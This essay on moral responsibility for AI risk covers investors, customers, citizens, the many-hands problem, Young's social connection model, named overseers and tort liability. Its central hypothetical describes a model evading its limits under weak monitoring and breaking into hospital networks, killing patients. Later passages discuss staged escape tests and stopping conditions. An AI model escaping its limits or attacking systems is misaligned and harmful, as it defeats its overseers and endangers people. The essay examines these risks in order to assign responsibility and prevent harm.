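Even an investor who has no effect on what a company does may profit from it. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended their first day of trading at just over $97. An investor who bought 100 shares at the offer price had gained about $1,400. If Anthropic wrongs people by putting them at risk, she has profited from that wrong, whether or not she helped to cause it.

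Nefsky separates the problem of explaining why people should help to prevent a harm when each contribution is tiny from the problem of explaining why they should avoid associating themselves with a harm that will happen anyway. Williams's chemist George faces the second problem, because the weapons research will continue whether or not he takes the job.

Daniel Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that someone who sincerely condemns an injustice shouldn't keep what she gained from it while its victims go uncompensated. If a woman is on holiday when a thief plants her neighbour's stolen roses in her garden, she has done nothing wrong, but she should give them back. Avia Pasternak adds that people who accept such benefits voluntarily can owe more than those who receive them by accident. On this view, a shareholder who chose her investment could owe more than a saver whose employer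 chose it for her.

The comparison with stolen roses is imperfect, because the $1,400 didn't come from the people at risk and she can't distribute it among all 8 billion of them. If she refused the profit, another investor would get it. She would do more good by giving the money to independent safety research or a campaign for a treaty.

Profiting from AI is more dangerous when it changes what people want. About a third of American wealth is in AI-linked shares, so millions of voters would lose money if governments slowed AI down. Someone who opposes a safety law to protect her savings is helping to continue the AI race as well as profiting from it.

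### Does a subscription pay for the next model?

Customers' money helps pay for future models. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Over those nine months it spent roughly $14 billion on infrastructure and computing power, according to Israel National News. thezvi calculates that before the share sale, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. So customers have covered most of its costs so far. Rapid revenue growth also helps persuade investors to invest more.

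A customer who paid $20 a month for those nine months supplied $180, about one part in 184 million of the revenue, and some of that paid for answering her own questions. Budolfson's objection applies strongly here, because a company with so much cash won't cancel a training run over slightly lower sales. When computing power is scarce, a customer who leaves may even free some of it for training.

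Large boycotts can still hurt a company. A 2020 survey cited by Broccardo and colleagues found that 38% of Americans were boycotting at least one company, up from 26% a year earlier. The best measurements come from groceries, because shops record every sale. Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu studied the 2023 boycott of Bud Light, which conservatives started after a transgender influencer promoted the beer. In the following three months, Bud Light purchases were about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years.

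The same researchers found that a 2020 boycott of Goya, a food company whose chief executive had praised President Trump, raised its sales by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more. Sales returned to normal within three weeks.

Bud Light's customers could easily switch to a similar beer, and many users of AI models can switch just as easily. Switching from one frontier company to another may reward the more careful one, but it doesn't slow the race. A boycott meant to slow the race would have to cover all the leading companies, and few people would give up tools they use for work every day.

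A large business customer has more influence than an ordinary one. A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on a model can ask for independent safety tests before it renews its contract, and the supplier may agree so as not to lose the contract. Ordinary customers have a weaker duty. When two products suit them equally well, they should choose the one from the company with the better safety record. But using a chatbot to plan a lesson doesn't make a teacher responsible for superintelligence.

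### Are citizens responsible for what their state allows?

Citizens may share responsibility for their state's policy even if their own votes did not affect it. If the United States had to compensate Australia for damage an AI agent did to a health data portal, taxpayers would pay, including those who have never used AI.

Anna Stilz argues in *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), roughly, that a democratic state that protects its citizens' basic rights acts on their behalf, so they share a duty to repair the wrongs it does. The duty applies even to people who voted against the government, but it doesn't make them guilty. Eric Beerbohm goes further in *In Our Name* (2012). He thinks citizens can be complicit in the unjust laws a democracy makes in their name, so they have to inform themselves and oppose those laws.

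In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Pasternak bases citizens' responsibility on their participation. Most citizens of a democracy knowingly help to maintain their state by obeying its laws, paying taxes and voting. If they do this willingly, the state can fairly ask them to help pay for its wrongs. Her argument doesn't cover people who take part only out of fear of the state, so it applies to many more Americans than Chinese.

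Holly Lawford-Smith disagrees in *Not in Their Name* (2019). She thinks the government, including politicians and officials, is the group agent that makes a state's decisions. In her view, ordinary citizens aren't members of that agent and have too little control over it to share its guilt. They vote every few years, usually for one of a few candidates whose views on AI may be unknown or equally bad.

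Lawford-Smith seems to be right that most people aren't to blame. Congress's failure to forbid a training run doesn't make the nurse in Ohio guilty of it. But, as Stilz says, she may still have to help pay for the damage in return for living under a state that protects her. She also still has a reason to vote carefully, because her vote might save lives.

Citizens also can't repair the harm after a catastrophe that kills everyone. If they owe anything for their state's part in that risk, they have to act beforehand, for example by accepting taxes for inspectors, slower growth in their savings or a longer wait for new medicines.

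### People with no vote where the companies are

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. In the hypothetical election, more than 38 of the 40 expected lives are those of people in other countries. An American who counted only the lives of other Americans would value her vote at 1.7 lives.

Many democratic theorists think everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin points out that this principle could give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, because so many decisions might affect distant people. The principle is therefore hard to apply to tax rates or school timetables. It fits superintelligence much better, since a bad launch could kill everyone. However, Americans are unlikely to let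 foreigners vote in their elections.

Voters in the Netherlands and Taiwan have more influence than they might expect, because they help choose governments that could slow training runs on other continents. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it needs the Dutch government's permission to export these machines to some countries. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. These voters therefore have a stronger duty to think about AI than most people outside the United States and China.

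The farmer in Malawi has no influence of this kind. But she can reasonably demand that Americans think of her when they vote, because their government may decide whether a company can put her life at risk.

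## How should responsibility be divided when many people contribute?

If a company puts the farmer in Malawi at risk, many people have usually contributed. Suppose that a week before a large training run, a safety team at a frontier company finds that the monitoring software misses about a third of the new model's attempts to get round its limits. The team recommends a delay, but an executive reads the warning and starts the run on time.

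The directors see the words "some monitoring issues" in a summary and don't ask what they mean. Forty engineers know about the warning and follow the executive's orders. The company's largest investor has spent months urging it to move faster. A regulator could demand the safety team's findings, but it has four inspectors for the whole industry, and voters didn't object when politicians cut its budget. During the run, the model breaks into hospital networks in several countries and shuts them down for two days, and three hundred patients die.

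Everyone involved has an excuse. The executive has seen a dozen similar warnings turn out to be false alarms. The directors say nobody told them how serious this one was. Each engineer says the company would have replaced her if she had refused, and the investor says he asked the company to move fast but never to be reckless. The head of the regulator blames budget cuts, and each voter points out that one vote wouldn't have prevented the cuts.

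So many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015) defines it as a situation in which we can reasonably hold a collective responsible for an outcome, but not any of the individuals in it.

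Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, define the problem more broadly, as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic, depending on why we want to assign responsibility. Their definition doesn't assume that a collective can be responsible. A gap in blame hardly matters if we want to compensate the patients' families, as long as somebody pays. But if we want to prevent the next accident, the dangerous gap is that nobody had the job of making sure the company acted on the warning.

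### Is some of the blame missing?

Even after we have blamed everyone who deserves it, their faults may seem too small for 300 deaths. Pettit compares this to a deficit in the accounts. He argues that the company, as a group agent, can be responsible for what remains. Otherwise, he warns, people could form a group to do something bad and arrange things so that none of them was fully to blame.

Blaming the company has practical advantages, since it can pay the families and change its rules. But Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that a court can fine a company whether or not it is a moral agent, and that individual officials still have to carry out any reforms. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that any good achieved by holding corporations morally responsible could be achieved without doing so.

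Erin Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, adds an objection about fairness. She imagines an engineer at a car company who votes against a cheap ignition switch, pleads with her superiors, writes to the directors and is demoted for it. The company uses the switch and six drivers die. If the company's blame passes to its members, the engineer gets a share of it, although she did everything anyone could reasonably ask. Pettit's defenders could reply that only the company is to blame, not its members. Miller thinks that blaming only the company would put no pressure on anyone to change it.

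Miller and Thompson both think a careful enquiry would find more individual fault than people expect. Thompson advises describing the outcome precisely. Perhaps nobody caused all the damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people failed to take particular precautions. He also thinks an executive can be at fault without having foreseen the exact mistake. An executive who rewards staff for finishing early should expect some of them to cut corners.

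Miller argues that people should take more care when they act as part of a large organisation. A driver who buys a car part with a one in a million chance of failing dangerously can ignore the risk, but a manufacturer that buys a million should expect about one dangerous failure. People with the knowledge and authority to change an organisation's rules also have what Miller calls caretaker responsibility. At the car company, these people had let three engineers settle a question of life and death by majority vote, in a joint report that left out the dissenter's reasons.

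On this approach, several people in the hospital case are individually at fault. The dozen earlier false alarms would excuse the executive only if he had good evidence that this was another. The directors failed as caretakers because they accepted a reporting system that reduced a serious warning to three vague words. The engineers knew enough to protest, and nothing suggests that any of them did.

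In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees also call claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility "too quick". Their later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation* (2017), shows that in a large class of cases where no single person dictates the result, a decision procedure can guarantee that somebody is responsible only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. For instance, the executive might be responsible for the start date and the directors for the reporting system, with nobody responsible for the whole disaster.

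Thompson concedes that even after an enquiry finds every individual fault, the harm can seem larger than those faults combined. Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, denies that any blame is left over. He argues that either some individual is responsible for a harm or nobody is, though a harm that is nobody's fault may still call for redress. His example is a university committee deciding whether to give a lecturer a permanent post. As with the board of three, the result depends on whether the members vote on each criterion or on the conclusion. Either procedure would give somebody grounds for complaint, so the committee isn't to blame for choosing one. But a lecturer who is turned down might still deserve another chance the following year.

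Szigeti's view also fits cases with only one contributor. A driver who glances at her phone and kills a child has made a common mistake. The harm seems much greater than her fault, but nobody concludes that a group must bear the rest of the blame. Blame depends mainly on how badly someone acted, so it needn't match the size of the loss, however many people were involved.

The three answers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Investigators should start with individuals, because those who ignored this warning may still be in a position to ignore the next one. The company should pay even if some of the harm was nobody's fault. Szigeti answers Pettit's worry about people hiding behind a group by arguing that anyone who deliberately arranges things to escape blame is to blame for doing that. An example would be an executive who tells his staff never to send him bad news in writing.

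### Why the shares needn't add up to 100%

Holding an executive more responsible does not leave less responsibility for everyone else, though people often argue as if it did. *Being implicated* shows this with a version of Virginia Held's case of a man trapped in a collapsed building. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear his cries and walk on, although any two of them together could have saved him. The paper suggests that it is fitting to be indignant with each of them over his death. It would be odd to be only a third as indignant with each as with a single passer-by who could have saved him alone.

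Criminal law works in a similar way. If two people plan and carry out a murder together, a court can convict both of murder, and it does not halve their sentences because there were two of them.

Compensation differs from blame because it is a fixed sum. If a court awards the patients' families $10 million for each death, they should receive $3 billion in total, and whatever the investor pays reduces what the company owes. Lawyers who argue about shares of the bill may give the impression that blame divides the same way.

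One person's conduct can still affect how much blame another deserves. If the executive had lied to the directors, they would be less to blame because they would have had less chance of discovering the truth, not because more of the blame had gone to him. In the example, he didn't lie, and the directors could have asked him.

Duties to prevent harm can overlap in the same way. Both pilots of an airliner have to check the instruments, and neither may skip the check because the other will do it. Likewise, a company and a regulator should both test a dangerous model. Each may relax because the other is checking, so each should have to record what it did.

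### Five principles for sharing a duty

Deciding who was to blame for the hospital deaths doesn't settle who should prevent future ones. To divide forward-looking responsibility for AI, Persson and Hedlund take five principles from the debate about who should deal with climate change. The principles of equality and need each have two versions, because each can apply to the responsibility itself or to the results it should produce.

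| Principle | Who should have more responsibility? | Who is that in the hospital case? |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whoever can do the job best | The executive, who can delay the run with one order |
| Equality | Everyone equally, or whoever can spread AI's risks and benefits more evenly | Everyone from directors to voters, or mainly governments |
| Desert | Whoever creates the risks or the possible benefits | The executive, the engineers and the investor |
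| Need | The people most vulnerable to AI, or whoever can best protect them | Hospital patients, or the company and the regulator |
| Ability | Whoever has the knowledge, money and power | The executive, the directors and the investor |

Desert usually concerns what people have already done. Persson and Hedlund also apply it before anyone gets hurt, by counting the creation of a risk as a kind of guilt.

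The executive bears a large share of the responsibility whether it is divided by effectiveness, desert or ability, because he creates the risk, understands it and can stop it. People who disagree about which principle is fairest can therefore still agree that he should have delayed the run.

The principles conflict over the engineers. They create the risk directly, so they bear a lot of responsibility under the principle of desert. One engineer has little power to stop the run, so she bears less under the principle of ability. But 40 engineers who refuse together have far more power, which is a reason for them to organise.

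The regulator's four inspectors can't study every company's tests, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But Persson and Hedlund argue that if somebody ought to carry a responsibility and lacks the ability, others have a duty to help increase that ability. Legislators should therefore hire more inspectors, and could charge the companies for them. Forty inspectors at $300,000 a year each would cost the whole industry only $12 million a year.

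Need is the hardest principle to apply. In climate ethics it usually means that poor and vulnerable people should do less. Persson and Hedlund worry that giving these people less responsibility for AI would also give them less influence, because they think responsibility and influence must go together. They compare separating the two to an annual meeting that holds a board responsible for an organisation's finances but forbids it to make financial decisions. So they see giving vulnerable people more responsibility as a way to press others to listen to them.

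This seems a roundabout way to help a hospital patient. She needs a right to information, protection and compensation, and she can have all three without being answerable for a company's monitoring software. The demand that influence match responsibility is more useful inside the company. If the head of the safety team is officially responsible for safety but the executive can override her whenever he likes, the company has made her take the blame for decisions she doesn't control.

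Persson and Hedlund also warn that giving capable people more responsibility may make them even more powerful. That depends on the duty. A duty to decide what is best for humanity would give the executive more power, but a duty to stop whenever the monitoring fails would take some away.

### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about people who, like the voters in this example, help sustain a harmful system without breaking any rules. Her main case in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is clothing made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt hasn't mistreated anyone, but her purchase is part of the process that keeps wages low and factories unsafe.

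Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, we look for the people at fault, such as a factory owner who locks the fire exits. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a responsibility to join others in changing it. She thinks we may criticise people who do nothing, but shouldn't blame them for the injustice as we blame the factory owner.

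Young suggests that people ask themselves about four things when deciding what to do:

- **Power:** how much they can influence the system. The investor could tell the company that he would accept a delay.
- **Privilege:** how much they gain from it. Someone who has grown rich from AI shares can afford to give up some of the profit.
- **Interest:** how much they stand to gain from changing it. Hospitals and their patients have a strong interest in making AI companies contain their models.
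- **Collective ability:** whether they belong to a group that can already act together. The engineers do, and so do members of a pension fund or a doctors' association.

Power is close to Persson and Hedlund's principle of ability, but collective ability adds what people can do through groups they belong to. An ordinary voter who can do almost nothing alone may belong to a trade union or a church that already has a meeting room, a mailing list and a lobbyist. Her best contribution may be to persuade it to campaign on the regulator's budget.

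Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, thinks Young lets people off too easily. If a voter has a responsibility to act this year and doesn't, then by next year she has failed in a duty, and it's hard to see why it would be wrong to blame her. If nobody could be blamed for past failures, people could neglect their duties forever and only ever be told to do better in future. Nussbaum seems right about someone who understood the danger and had an easy way to help, but less so about someone who had never heard of the regulator.

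Young's model also shouldn't replace the liability model where somebody is plainly at fault. The executive could escape blame for the hospital deaths if we attributed them to a system in which everyone took part.

### Why blame comes too late

Blame is useless after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and it would also do little after smaller ones. At $10 million per death, an accident that killed a million people would create claims of $10 trillion, about five times Anthropic's value when it went public. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid the very largest disasters.

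Blame after the event also depends on luck. If the model had not reached the hospitals, most people would never have heard of the executive's decision, although it would have been just as reckless.

Investigating smaller failures afterwards is still useful if the investigators name the people who made the decisions. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately not doing so. Its report contained phrases such as "information was not shared", so readers couldn't tell who had failed to share it or which jobs needed redesigning. One of the commission's chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have destroyed its credibility. He may have been right about a commission made up of politicians, and Thompson recommends choosing more independent investigators.

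### Making people answerable beforehand

Thompson mainly proposes appointing named overseers to watch for dangerous weaknesses in an organisation and recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, we know whom to blame even when many people contributed to a disaster. The overseers should be independent and well informed, but this is difficult because people learn most about a company by working closely with its staff, and may then become their friends. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could face this problem. Rotating them between companies might help, although each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

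Britain has tried something similar with its banks. Since 2016, banks have had to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can punish the manager in charge of the relevant area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. After a computer upgrade in 2018 locked customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that a supplier was ready. His fine was small and came five years after the failure, but he had known in advance that he was responsible for that area.

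A similar rule for AI should name the person who can actually stop a training run, or companies will appoint a scapegoat. In the hospital case, the executive would have had to sign a statement that he had read the warning, explain why he was overriding it and send both documents to every director. He might still have started the run, but the directors couldn't have claimed they weren't told.

Published stopping conditions would have made it even harder for the executive to go ahead. If the company had announced that it would never start a run when its monitoring software missed more than 5% of staged escape attempts, he would have had to break a public promise, and any engineer who refused to take part could have cited that promise.

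Such conditions have two weaknesses. Staff can make the staged attempts too easy, so outsiders should design some of them. A company can also loosen a condition when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A law could require several months' notice of any such change and forbid changes during a run.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe as well as the harm they cause. A company would owe extra damages if its AI system caused a limited harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate.

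Suppose runs like the one in the example have a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that kills 300 people, and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone. The risk to everyone is 800 expected deaths per run, or $8 billion at $10 million per death. Since only one run in ten leads to a lawsuit, the court would have to add $80 billion, ten times that amount, to the $3 billion for the families. A company that expected to pay this much would have a strong reason to repair its monitoring software before the run.

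This works only for small risks. If the chance of killing everyone were 1 in 100,000, the extra damages would be $8 trillion, which no AI company could pay. Weil would require companies to carry insurance, so that insurers would inspect them before an accident, but insurers couldn't pay that much either. For risks of this size, a government has to refuse permission for the run. American courts may resist even the smaller award of $80 billion. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and this award would be almost 27 times the $3 billion in compensation.

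Punishing near misses could also encourage companies to hide them. American pilots, by contrast, can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the reports help other pilots avoid the same mistakes. A law could use both approaches, because Weil's applies only when somebody has been hurt and can sue. It could protect an engineer who reports an escape that did no damage, and still make the company pay when an escape shuts down a hospital.
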